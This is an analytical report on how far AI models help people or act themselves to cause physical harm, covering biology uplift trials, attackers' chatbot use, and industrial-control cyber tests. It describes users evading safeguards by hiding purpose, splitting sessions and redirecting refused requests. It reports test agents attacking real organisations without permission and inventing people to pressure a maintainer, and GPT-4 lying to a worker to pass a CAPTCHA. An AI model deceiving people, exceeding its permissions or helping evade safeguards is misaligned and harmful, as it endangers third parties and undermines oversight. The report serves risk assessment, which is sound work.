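People who think that physical skill still protects us can point to the completion rates. About 95% of participants failed to complete the core sequence, even though they had a fully equipped laboratory, the right materials somewhere on the shelves, no fear of arrest, and some of the best models without their safety filters. A real attacker would have to find the laboratory and materials first. Hong and colleagues also simplified the DNA task and let participants do the tasks separately rather than as one continuous project.

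The individual tasks fit this explanation less well. More than half of the participants without models managed to grow cells, far more than Hong and colleagues had expected, although the task was supposed to be hard because it relies on tacit knowledge. In the DNA task, a good part of the difficulty was choosing the right pieces from a list of sequences. That needs no manual skill and a computer ought to do it well, but the models often chose wrongly.

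*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) used the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks to examine how much these mistakes mattered. In the original analysis, 56 people with models had requested the correct DNA pieces but only 12 (21%) completed the task, which seemed to show that most people failed at the manual work. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. According to the notebooks, only 29 people used both the right pieces and a workable method in their last attempt, so the success rate for the manual work could be as high as 12/29, or 41%.

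This is persuasive evidence that bad advice held people back, in addition to poor manual skill. The 41% is probably too high for novices in general, because people who got through the choice of pieces may also have been more careful at the bench. The reanalysis also covers only people who had models, so it does not show that better advice would have put them ahead of the people using search engines.

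Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. They expect that a new trial could find greater uplift. *BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason for caution. It tested nine models on 149 tasks in which scientists had adapted a published procedure to a new experiment. Claude Opus 5 did best, scoring 59.2% of the available points, and the others scored between 34.1% and 47.1%. A lost point does not always mean a ruined experiment, but even the newest models still omit or get wrong much of what a working biologist would do.

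In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026), SecureBio scientists Jia, Bostock and Mak go further. Drawing on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, they argue that the simplest way to misuse biology needs only basic skills, so security experts should not count on would-be attackers being inexperienced. Many beginners succeeded at growing cells, which supports their point about basic skills but doesn't show that such skills are enough for an attack. Very few of the same beginners could complete the whole core sequence.

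The claim that the users were unpractised also has some support. Four hours of training is short, and someone planning an attack might spend months learning to get good answers. But in Hong and colleagues' trial, people who used the models more were not measurably better at growing cells. More practice of the same kind might therefore help less than people expect, while learning how to check an answer might help more.

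Both explanations could be partly right. If a better model had led all 60 people who requested materials for the DNA task to the right pieces and method, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 would have completed it instead of 12. That is about twice as many, but more than half of the 60 would still have failed at the manual work.

A laboratory trial with 2026 models would be the best way to find out, but nobody appears to have published one by November 2026. Reflection AI says it is in the early stages of its own laboratory trials for more capable models. Such trials are slow and expensive. If completion rates were as low as in 2025, a standard calculation suggests that a trial would need about 440 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, nearly six times as many as Hong and colleagues had. Their eight-week trial ended in August 2025, and its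 results appeared in February 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic had each released a newer model before the trial ended.

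## What people planning harm have obtained from chatbots

Police files, court papers and AI companies' records describe people who intended harm, unlike the volunteers in uplift trials, but these sources have no comparison group. A bomber's questions to a chatbot show that he used it. To judge whether it made a difference, we would also need to know what it answered, whether he relied on the answer, and what he could have found with a search engine. Most published accounts cover little more than the questions.

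### Two bombings

On 1 January 2025 Matthew Livelsberger, a US Army Green Beret, shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas, just before the truck exploded. According to police statements in Fortune's *Man who exploded Tesla Cybertruck outside Trump hotel used ChatGPT to plan* (2025), he had asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. MS NOW's *New Year’s incidents highlight the rise of AI-enabled terror* adds that he asked how to put together an explosive. The local sheriff said it was the first US case he knew of in which someone had used ChatGPT to help build a device.

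A commentary in Fortune (2025) pointed out that police described the questions but not the answers. OpenAI said in a statement, preserved by the AI Incident Database, that ChatGPT had given warnings and information already public on the internet. If so, a search engine could have supplied the same facts, perhaps with more effort from the user. The explosion slightly injured seven people and barely damaged the hotel. Nothing published shows that it would have been smaller, or would not have happened, without the chatbot.

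The bombing in Palm Springs, California, is better documented. Guy Bartkus set off a car bomb outside a fertility clinic there on 17 May 2025, killing himself and injuring four people. The Justice Department's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support* announces charges against an alleged accomplice, Daniel Park. It cites records from an AI chat application in which Bartkus researched how to make powerful explosions, three days before Park came to stay with him in January. NBC Los Angeles' *FBI says Palm Springs bombing suspects used AI chat program* (2025) notes that officials did not name the application. They also did not publish its answers.

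Park's alleged contribution was much more tangible. Prosecutors say he shipped about 180 pounds of an explosive ingredient, paid for 90 pounds more, and ran experiments with Bartkus in a garage. The two men also had other sources of knowledge. The Los Angeles Times' *Palm Springs accomplice fled to Europe after supplying ingredient for bomb* (2025) cites law enforcement sources who described Bartkus as skilled in assembling explosive devices. Park allegedly had a recipe similar to the one used in Oklahoma City in 1995, long before chatbots. The chatbot may have saved Bartkus time or corrected a mistake, but the materials and hands-on practice came from elsewhere.

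### Answers minutes before a shooting

Some of what ChatGPT told the suspect in the Florida State University shooting of 17 April 2025 is public. Phoenix Ikner, a 20-year-old student, is awaiting trial for the attack, which killed two people and wounded at least five. Orlando Weekly reports that he had exchanged more than 13,000 messages with ChatGPT since March 2024. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, says in Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026) that Ikner asked which gun and ammunition to use. WLRN (2026) reports that ChatGPT told him when the student union would be busiest and, three minutes before the shooting began, how to release his shotgun's safety catch.

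Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier has opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI. In his office's announcement, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, he says that "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder". OpenAI replied that the bot is "not responsible", according to Ars Technica's *Florida probes ChatGPT role in mass shooting* (2026).

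A person who gave those answers knowing what they were for might well be guilty of a crime, but that doesn't mean the answers helped much. A student can see when the union is full, and a manual or an online video explains a safety catch. The timing of the last answer is more troubling, because a gunman who could not work his weapon might have given up or drawn attention to himself, though a search would probably have taken little longer.

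### What a list of cases can show

The most extensive count comes from the Southport Inquiry, a British public inquiry set up after the murder of three girls in 2024. Head Topics' *Southport Inquiry* reports that the inquiry reviewed more than 30 cases involving eleven AI models and heard that AI had directly assisted attacks that killed over 70 people. The figures need some caution because the article gives the wrong month for one of the shootings. The list includes an attack in Las Vegas in which only the attacker died; an attack near the Red Fort in Delhi in November 2025, for which an engineer used ChatGPT and YouTube to research explosives; and a stabbing in Pirkkala, Finland, by a 16-year-old who allegedly got a map of the school from ChatGPT.

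At most 70 people died in attacks whose perpetrators had used AI. If the attackers had only had a search engine, anywhere from none to all of those people might still be alive. Brian Fishman, who heads OpenAI's policy on strategic risks, told the inquiry that the number of cases was unsurprising because ChatGPT is so widely used. About one in eight people worldwide use general-purpose AI, so even if attackers used it no more often than everyone else, about one in eight of them would leave a chat history. A long list of users who turned violent is therefore weak evidence that chatbots make violence more likely or more deadly.

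Conversations with chatbots can also expose a plot. In September 2026 an American AI company told the FBI that a user had written about violent attacks and discussed weapons for them. The FBI alerted the Hungarian police, who detained a 16-year-old at his home in Győr, according to 444.hu's *Az FBI szólt a magyar rendőrségnek, hogy egy 16 éves győri fiú* (2026). Head Topics reports that OpenAI alone referred more than 200 cases of apparently credible and imminent attack planning to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026.

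An 18-year-old killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on 10 February 2026. Q107's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy* reports that OpenAI had banned her account the previous June and considered telling the police, but decided against it. She then opened a second account. After the shooting, theBreaker.news noted that her questions and ChatGPT's answers were still secret. The police have the transcripts, according to CP24 (2026), and a coroner's inquest will examine the part AI played. The reporting so far documents a missed warning, which is a serious failure but not evidence that ChatGPT helped her.

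### A rocket programme in Yemen

A group of weapons engineers in northern Yemen used Claude in place of human programmers to write guidance software for a rocket, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. A search engine could not have done this work. The engineers ran several copies of Claude at once and gave each a role, such as writing code or reviewing it. Claude's safeguards blocked many of their requests, but the engineers hid their purpose and split the work across sessions, and some requests got through.

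The group test-fired a guided rocket. The test apparently failed, and within hours the engineers asked Claude why. Anthropic has no evidence that the group ever fielded a working weapon. It banned their accounts, but they had already built simulation tools that run without Claude.

In this case the model did skilled work that someone would otherwise have had to do, which is a much bigger contribution than finding a fact. The people it helped already had the hardware and much of the expertise. The public record doesn't show how long human programmers or a rival company's model would have taken to do the same work.

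### Five cases in biology

The same report describes five biology cases. Anthropic believes they are the first that any company has published about possible use of its own platform for biological weapons. All five involve working scientists who used Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it.

| Research | What Claude supplied | What the safeguards did | Evidence of physical work |
|---|---|---|---|
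| Altering chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus | Later editing of research documents, and code for the platform through which the scientists reached AI models | Blocked the original grant application | Later documents suggest that the project went beyond a proposal |
| Bird flu's adaptation to mammals | Help with study design, data analysis and writing | Confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models | The group probably had virus samples, but the plan was at an early stage |
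| How orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, evade immunity | A complete grant application in about an hour | Allowed it | The application described a high-containment laboratory |
| Animal venoms | Help with a catalogue and with software for designing variants | Allowed most of it | None described |
| Redesign of toxins by computer | Help with the research and with progress reports | Allowed most of it | None described |

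Anthropic could not establish what the scientists intended and does not claim they meant harm. It had some reasons for suspicion. The chikungunya work was to take place at a military research institute, although the application presented the researchers as civilians. In the toxin case, the user told Claude to keep the identities of the toxins vague in official reports. But scientists in a country that Anthropic blocks have to disguise their location to use Claude for any purpose, including finding a cure. The venom project's stated aim was to find painkillers and other medicines, and research on how a virus becomes more dangerous can also help people recognise a natural outbreak early.

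The scientists may not know what their work is for. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, where most of the thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive science. This is a good reason not to rely on a user's explanation of their work. It also makes suspicion very hard to disprove, because ordinary research and a well-hidden weapons programme would look alike in the logs. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to state institutions it considers adversarial, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

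In the orthopoxvirus case, Claude mainly saved time, because trained virologists can write their own grant applications. Anthropic judges that Claude's help with the bird flu research was limited and mostly clerical. In the chikungunya case, the platform's operators sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse, so the realistic alternative to Claude was another chatbot, not a search engine. One company's refusal does little to slow the work in such a case, even if the models together make a large difference.

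Anthropic concludes that the cases are evidence of state-linked researchers evading its controls, "not of the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude". Outsiders cannot check this because the company withheld the names of the countries and laboratories. The Greek news site Enikos reports that Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, told the New York Times that chatbots' net effect on today's biological risk was relatively limited. But *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) cites a survey of over 100 national security experts, 70% of whom thought that AI meaningfully raises the risk of someone developing a biological weapon or will do so within two to three years, a figure that combines judgements about the present with forecasts.

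### The experts' transcripts

The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article from April, describes more than a dozen conversations that biosecurity experts had with chatbots and shared with the Times. The chatbots explained how to buy genetic material, make it into a weapon and release it in public, and some suggested ways to avoid detection. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist whom an AI company had hired to test an unreleased model, said it answered questions he "hadn't thought to ask". Another scientist asked Google's Deep Research tool how to make a virus that had once caused a pandemic. He found its 8,000-word answer partly inaccurate but thought it could still significantly help someone with bad intentions.

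Nobody made a weapon from these conversations. The closest thing to a physical test was in 2023, when Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used ChatGPT to help work out how to assemble a deadly pathogen. He put the unassembled ingredients in test tubes, and a colleague took them to a meeting at the White House. This showed that an expert could obtain the ingredients, but it did not show that a novice could assemble them.

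Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all replied that the conversations did not contain enough detail to let someone cause harm. Google also made a separate defence, that what Gemini had told Esvelt was publicly available. This second defence concerns what someone could learn without a chatbot, and it is weaker than it sounds because finding scattered papers and combining them correctly takes work. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, adds in the Enikos report that a chatbot will answer any number of follow-up questions and help with problems as they arise. The claim about missing detail concerns the later stages of an attack, and it fits the laboratory trial in which novices with models did no better overall than those without.

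The evidence is less reassuring about people with training. The Times showed the transcripts to seven experts. One of them, Jens Kuhn, said that experienced people often find it harder to turn a virus into a weapon than to make the virus, and that the logistical advice could help them refine a plan. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai in New York, also worried about experienced users, though he doubted that an amateur could build a virus, which he compared to taking a Swiss watch apart and putting it back together.

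The experts knew what to ask and presumably shared their most alarming examples, so the transcripts show what chatbots will sometimes supply, not what any attacker has received. The same is true of a test by the US Government Accountability Office. Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours* reports that the office's investigators got attack plans from four leading chatbots.

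### No mass-casualty attack on record

As of November 2026, there appears to be no public record of a language model helping with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack that caused mass casualties. The closest known case is a plot that police in the Indian state of Gujarat say they stopped. They arrested a doctor and accused him of trying to extract ricin, a poison that does not spread from person to person, for an attack on behalf of Islamic State. A lead investigator told the Times that the doctor had sought advice from ChatGPT and AI-powered Google searches. OpenAI replied that, judging from public reports, he had looked for information that was already accessible online.

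The absence of a successful attack is weak evidence because such attacks were rare before chatbots. The Times counts only a few dozen biological attacks since 1970, all fairly small. Suppose, for illustration, that without language models a mass-casualty attack with one of these weapons would happen on average once every 40 years. ChatGPT has been available for four years. If attacks occur independently at a steady rate, and the expected number in a period is λ, the chance of none is e^(−λ).

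| Effect of models on the rate of attacks | Expected attacks in four years | Chance of seeing none |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.1 | 90% |
| Twice as many | 0.2 | 82% |
| Ten times as many | 1 | 37% |

Someone who initially thought "no change" and "twice as many" equally likely should now give the doubling a probability of about 48%, down from 50%. If the choice were between no change and a tenfold increase, the probability of the increase would fall from 50% to 29%. Even these small shifts overstate the evidence from four quiet years, because the early chatbots were much weaker and an attack can take years to prepare.

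The years without such an attack are strong evidence against more extreme claims. If models had already given 100 willing attackers a 5% chance each of succeeding in a given year, we would expect five attacks a year, and the chance of a year with none would be below 1%. So either very few people want to carry out such an attack, or a chatbot's help is not enough to enable them to do it.

Failed attempts would be more informative than successful ones, because there are probably more of them. But Inglesby points out that nobody knows how many biological plots have failed, how many the authorities have stopped, or how many plotters gave up because the work was too hard. Investigators may also miss a model's role in a plot they uncover, since someone who runs an open-weight model on his own computer leaves no chat history with any company.

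## Physical effects through computers and networks

Someone who gets advice from a chatbot still has to do the physical work. Sabotaging machinery through the computers that control it takes much less physical work, because the machinery is already in place and carries out the commands it accepts. If an agent could do this without human help, its lack of a body would be little protection.

Factories, power grids and waterworks rely on programmable logic controllers, small computers wired to sensors and equipment. *PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the cycle that a controller repeats: it reads its sensors, uses its program and the operators' settings to determine what should happen next, and sends commands to valves, motors or switches. The equipment changes the physical process, and the sensors register the change in the next cycle. In a water tank, for example, a controller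 might run a pump until the water reaches a set level. Anyone who can alter that setting can change how much water the pump moves without touching the equipment.

These controllers used to be hard to reach. Hammer writes in *The Password Was Still the Factory Default*, a newsletter post about American utilities, that thirty years ago a person had to walk into a waterworks to change its chemical dosing. Now operators log in from home, and suppliers log in from other states.

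A command that a controller accepts may not have the effect an attacker wants. The controller keeps correcting the process, so it may undo the change a moment later. Many plants also have separate safety systems that shut equipment down in dangerous conditions, and mechanical parts, such as pressure-relief valves, that work without software.

### Sabotage before language models

The best-known attack of this kind used Stuxnet, malicious software that interfered with the centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main uranium enrichment plant. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) uses inspectors' reports to estimate the damage. Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, more than a tenth of the 8,692 installed at the peak. Albright, Brannan and Walrond considered Stuxnet a reasonable but unproven explanation,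 partly because up to 10% of these centrifuges broke every year anyway. The plant's output of enriched uranium rose over the same months, though it stayed well below what the centrifuges were designed to produce.

In *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, a February 2017 summary from the Belfer Center, Rebecca Slayton of Cornell University estimated that Stuxnet had set back Iran's nuclear programme by less than three months. She adds that the attack probably cost the United States and Israel, which she names as the attackers, more than it cost Iran. Their greatest expense was intelligence. For example, they needed to know how the Natanz plant controlled the pressure in its centrifuges, and engineers often share such details without storing them on a computer. The plant's control systems also had no internet connection, so somebody had to carry the software inside, perhaps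 without knowing it.

In a later analysis quoted by the Iran Times, Albright and colleagues concluded that destroying centrifuges through a cyberattack may be harder than people commonly think. They added that losing 1,000 centrifuges could still have been serious, since Iran might have had the materials for only 12,000 to 15,000 in total.

In December 2015, hackers who had spent months inside the networks of three regional power companies in Ukraine switched off equipment and cut electricity to about 225,000 customers. Engineers restored the supply within about six hours, largely by operating switches by hand at substations. A second attack a year later used software that could operate substation equipment automatically, and it cut off about a fifth of Kyiv's power for roughly an hour. The security firm Dragos later concluded that the attackers had also tried to cause lasting damage to equipment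 but failed. In 2020, US prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over a hacking campaign that included both blackouts.

In 2017, investigators found the Triton malware at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. It targeted the system that shuts the plant down in an emergency. If that system had stopped working, a later fault or attack could have caused an explosion or released toxic gas. But the malware caused an error, and the safety system shut the plant down as designed. US prosecutors later charged an employee of a research institute belonging to Russia's defence ministry.

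Prosecutors or researchers have linked all these attacks to states, and none is known to have killed anyone. For Stuxnet and the blackouts, this is partly because the attackers had limited aims or engineers could repair the damage quickly. For Triton, it seems to be largely because the attackers made a mistake, so the lack of deaths is weak evidence about how much harm that attack could have done.

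Attacks with physical effects are still uncommon. Waterfall Security Solutions, which sells protection for industrial systems, counted 57 such attacks worldwide in 2025, according to TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes*. Most of the American cases that Hammer describes were minor. In 2024, for instance, hackers made a water tank in Muleshoe, Texas, overflow for 30 to 45 minutes. He writes that no cyberattack has blacked out the US grid or delivered contaminated water to an American tap.

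Attacks in 2026 have been more disruptive. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) reports that over six months attackers caused flooding or loss of pressure at water utilities in at least seven US states, and put a British gas-turbine plant out of action for four days. Nobody has publicly attributed any of these incidents to AI.

Many people can now send a command to an industrial controller, but far fewer know which commands would break something. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) gives examples collected by the security company Kaspersky. An intruder who evidently understood refrigeration destroyed the compressors at an Israeli food producer, whose engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system. A malicious program aimed at Israeli water plants could spread, but its developer never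 finished the part that was supposed to affect the water.

### Models on test networks

A model that could supply this engineering knowledge would remove an obstacle that has stopped many attackers. But most tests of models' hacking ability have covered ordinary computer networks.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practice attacks. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company's network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish this range, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The model did not finish "Cooling Tower", a range that imitates an industrial control system, but it got stuck in the sections that resemble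 an office network, so the failure revealed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the model finished "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower", the industrial range, in three of ten. No model had completed "Cooling Tower" before. Ten attempts are too few to estimate a success rate precisely (the 95% interval for three successes in ten is about 7% to 65%), but even one success shows that the model could complete the range. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls for AI, adds that the ability to break into a weakly defended company network without human help is no longer limited to a few closed models.

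Zhou and colleagues came closer to physical equipment by connecting four commercial controllers to computer simulations of tanks and heating processes. They gave agents based on five models network access to one controller at a time, a description of the process, and a harmful goal, such as keeping a tank too full for 30 seconds. Each agent had to work out how to communicate with the controller and which settings mattered.

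| Furthest point the agent reached | Runs |
|---|---|
| Never read valid data from the controller | 98 |
| Read data, but changed nothing that affected the process | 5 |
| Changed something relevant, but could not hold the harmful state | 62 |
| Held the harmful state for the required time | 75 |
| Total | 240 |

The success rate averaged 31% but differed greatly between models. GPT 5.5 succeeded in 38 of its 48 runs, while the other four models together succeeded in 37 of 192. In a further comparison, Zhou and colleagues gave the agents fuller readings from the simulated process. Among agents that had changed a relevant setting, the success rate rose from 44% to 64%.

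This weakens Slayton's argument that physical sabotage needs knowledge attackers can get only by spying on the plant, because the agents learned some of it by changing a setting and observing what happened. But the simulated processes were simple compared with a centrifuge plant, and no operator was there to notice the experiments. At Natanz, the same trial and error might have broken a few centrifuges and alerted the engineers.

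The consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton built a more realistic test, with real controllers, a motor and a robotic arm in an isolated laboratory. According to Help Net Security, AI models achieved all eight of the test's objectives. In one run they got from the edge of the network to the zone that controls the machinery in just over 16 minutes, and in another they took control of the arm and moved it. InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026) notes that people had to approve each step that exploited a weakness or could have a physical effect. Booz Allen, which sells cybersecurity services, describes the findings as preliminary.

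Models seem to be better at planning such attacks than at carrying them out. The security firm Frenos asked ten models to plan attacks on simulated water and power systems, and the three best produced workable plans in about 90% of attempts. But Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* reports that the plans sometimes left out critical steps or assumed access that the attacker did not have, so "workable" somewhat overstates their quality.

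### A range and a defended plant

AISI's ranges are easier targets than many real networks because the model starts with access to the network, nobody tries to stop it, and it is not penalized for setting off alarms. Zhou and colleagues also left out human operators, and they did not test whether the states their agents produced would damage real equipment. Booz Allen included firewalls and other protections, which slowed the models and sometimes blocked them. In one run, a setting on the equipment itself prevented the models from starting a motor remotely.

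Alarms matter because an attacker who fails may not get another chance. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, as *Sovereign by necessity?* reports, considered current models' attacks noisy and fairly easy to detect in March 2026. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a study published in June, likewise found that models left warning signals when they faced defences. Suppose that each attempt has a chance p of succeeding, and that each failure has a chance d of getting the attacker locked out for good. The chance that the attacker eventually succeeds is then

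p / (p + (1 − p)d).

On a test range d is zero, so an attacker who keeps trying will eventually succeed. If p is 0.3, the rate on AISI's industrial range, and d is 0.1, the chance of eventual success is 81%. If d is 0.9, it falls to 32%, barely above the 30% chance for a single attempt. Good monitoring can therefore greatly reduce an attacker's chance of eventual success, even if it doesn't make any single attempt harder.

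Many real targets have poor monitoring. Hammer cites a US Environmental Protection Agency finding that more than 70% of the water systems it had inspected since September 2023 were violating basic cybersecurity requirements. Some still used default passwords. The US has about 50,000 community water systems, most of them small and without an IT department, so an undefended range may be a fairly good model of them, though it is a poor model of a large refinery.

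People have already used language models against such targets. In a campaign that began in 2025, an unidentified attacker used Claude and OpenAI's GPT models to break into Mexican government networks, including the network of a water utility serving the Monterrey region. WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* reports that Claude identified a system connected to the water equipment as a valuable target and looked for ways to reach it. The attempt failed. Dragos, which investigated, found that the models greatly sped up the use of existing techniques but invented no new ones.

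US agencies have also warned that attackers are using AI-generated scripts against a widely used family of Siemens controllers. TechRadar's *Hackers are using “evolved” capabilities in AI-generated malware* quotes them as saying that the scripts are "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time" attackers need. Years earlier, Ralph Langner, who analysed Stuxnet's code, warned in Dark Reading's *Stuxnet's Earlier Version Much More Powerful And Dangerous, New Analysis Finds* that only the inventors of an attack need to be brilliant. Once they have packaged it as easy-to-use software, others need far less skill to launch it. A model that writes working scripts on request might have the same effect, but neither the Mexican case nor the agencies' warning is evidence that AI has yet caused physical damage.

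### Agents that attacked without permission

In those cases a person chose the target. In 2026, AI companies and AISI also disclosed that their agents had attacked real systems without being asked to.

In June, AI agents breached a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. METR investigated and found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents joined the attack, which seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the test was scored. In late July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests. A malicious software package from one of the models ran on 15 systems.

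AISI has published a fuller account of its own case in its *Incident Report*. It ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models in July. The report lists 19 actions that agents took against real people or organisations without permission, in nine runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 and one with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious incident, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer, who rejected the code. AISI stopped all the runs within about an hour of discovering the problem, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier.

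The nine runs are about a fifth of the 43 in which AISI used Mythos 5. We shouldn't expect such a high rate in ordinary use, because AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters. Some of the instructions also wrongly implied that the task had no permitted solution. But AISI says this does not fully explain the behaviour, since agents sometimes broke the rules even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

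### Why the known effects stayed digital

The public accounts of these incidents describe no physical damage or injury. AISI found no real-world harm from its own incident, though it warned that in several cases vigilant people had only narrowly prevented a worse outcome.

The incidents are strong evidence against relying on digital confinement. The agents had no bodies and were supposed to work only on test problems, but they reached computers belonging to people who had no part in the tests. AISI's agents did not have to break out of their test environment to do this, because they had an internet connection.

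They are much weaker evidence about whether an agent could cause physical harm. The agents were trying to complete tests, and what could help them was on other computers. Damaging a pump, for example, would not have improved their scores. The lack of physical harm therefore doesn't show that they couldn't cause it.

An intruder can also affect machinery without meaning to. Hammer describes a February 2020 attack in which ransomware, software that locks files until the victim pays, spread from a US gas operator's office network to the screens its control-room staff relied on. The attackers never reached the controllers, but the company shut its pipeline down for about two days. An agent that put malicious code on computers it knew nothing about could accidentally cause a similar shutdown.

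Even so, an agent that meant to do serious damage would face the same obstacles as human attackers. It would have to find equipment that could cause such damage, understand the process, get past the safety systems and go unnoticed for long enough to succeed. The 2026 tests suggest that models are getting better at the first two, but provide little evidence about the others.

### How much harm such an attack could do

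Sabotaging a plant that already stores dangerous material avoids one of the main obstacles to building a CBRN weapon, which is obtaining or making that material. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The leak shows how much harm an industrial site can do when its protections fail, though it was not caused by a cyberattack. To cause a similar disaster on purpose, an attacker would have to find a site that stores as much poison near as many people, and then defeat several layers of protection, some of them purely mechanical.

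Long power cuts can also kill. Texas officials attributed 246 deaths to the winter storm of February 2021, when millions of homes lost electricity, many of them for days. The Ukrainian blackouts were far shorter. A cyberattack that cut power for as long as the Texas storm did would probably have to destroy equipment that takes time to replace, such as large transformers.

At worst, a cyber-physical attack could kill as many people as a chemical weapon, or more. It is much less likely to match a nuclear weapon or a contagious pathogen, because the harm is limited to what the equipment can do and doesn't spread from person to person. Operators can also often switch to manual control.

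An agent might make up for this by attacking many plants at once, since copies of it could work in parallel and many plants use the same equipment. Hackers reached 30 water systems in Minnesota in July 2026, according to TechRadar. But differences between plants would slow such a campaign. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, agents read valid data from two of the four controllers in 118 of 120 runs, but from the other two in only 24 of 120. Zhou and colleagues expect better models to overcome these differences.

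Cyber-physical attacks are also much more frequent than CBRN attacks. If models doubled the number of attacks from the 57 that Waterfall counted in 2025, the additional attacks would cause considerable disruption and expense but, judging by the record so far, few deaths. That would change if even one of them disabled a safety system like the one Triton targeted and the plant then had a serious fault.

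## People, laboratories and robots as a model's hands

An agent that cannot reach a machine through a network might still pay someone to go to the machine, order work from a laboratory, or control a robot. The protection from having no body then depends on how well these substitutes work and whether anyone involved is likely to notice the danger and refuse to help.

### The worker and the CAPTCHA

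The best-known case of a model enlisting a person happened before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. The Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, was testing whether GPT-4 could gather resources and copy itself without human help. One obstacle was a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep software out. The model wrote to a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, it replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

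The researchers helped GPT-4 a good deal, though people often retell this as something it did alone. The model couldn't use a web browser, so a researcher carried out its commands by hand, and the researchers also gave it hints. The test showed that a model could produce a convincing lie when a task called for one, but not that GPT-4 could find, hire and pay a worker by itself. The worker also had little reason to be careful, because the favour took a moment and seemed harmless.

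### A marketplace for errands

RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026 for AI agents to hire people, lets an agent advertise a task, choose a worker and pay through a software interface. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) reports the company's count of more than 776,000 sign-ups, and RentAHuman now claims over 787,000 profiles. Not all of these people are looking for work. The JURIST commentator, for example, signed up mostly out of curiosity.

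Many of the early jobs were stunts. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* describes an agent that offered $100 to anyone who would stand in a crowd with a sign saying that an AI had paid for it, and says the site was probably a gimmick. Other jobs were ordinary errands. In Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for paid manual labor tasks*, an agent helping to run a convention paid someone to deliver beer when supplies ran low. The start-up investor Y Combinator has published the company's description of a laundromat that an AI manages. But Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) reports that its writer earned nothing.

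Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected the 303 advertisements visible on the site on 20 February. Of these, 99 (32.7%) had come through channels meant for software. This doesn't prove that an agent decided to post them, because a person can write a script that does the same. Some patterns suggest automation, such as one account that posted 20 advertisements, typically 28 seconds apart. The site labelled all 99 as coming from humans, so workers had no reliable way to tell who or what was hiring them.

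Only 14 of the advertisements required someone to be at a particular place, and workers seem to have taken few jobs of any kind. According to one of Mehta and Deshkumar's tables, workers had filled 0.8% of the 12,049 places on offer. (They write that 97.4% of the advertisements were at least partly filled, but another table lists more than half as still open.) At that stage the site was better evidence that agents can offer jobs than that people do them.

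Mehta and Deshkumar also found six types of abuse. Twelve advertisements asked workers to check facts or photograph places in ways that could serve as reconnaissance, and eight wanted people to open accounts for someone else. The rest involved impersonation, fake social media activity, getting round login checks, and referral fraud. None of the six types was violent. Seven simple filters would have flagged 52 advertisements, only one of them wrongly, but the site apparently had no such screening. (The six types add up to only 35 cases, although the test of the filters counts 51, so the total is uncertain.)

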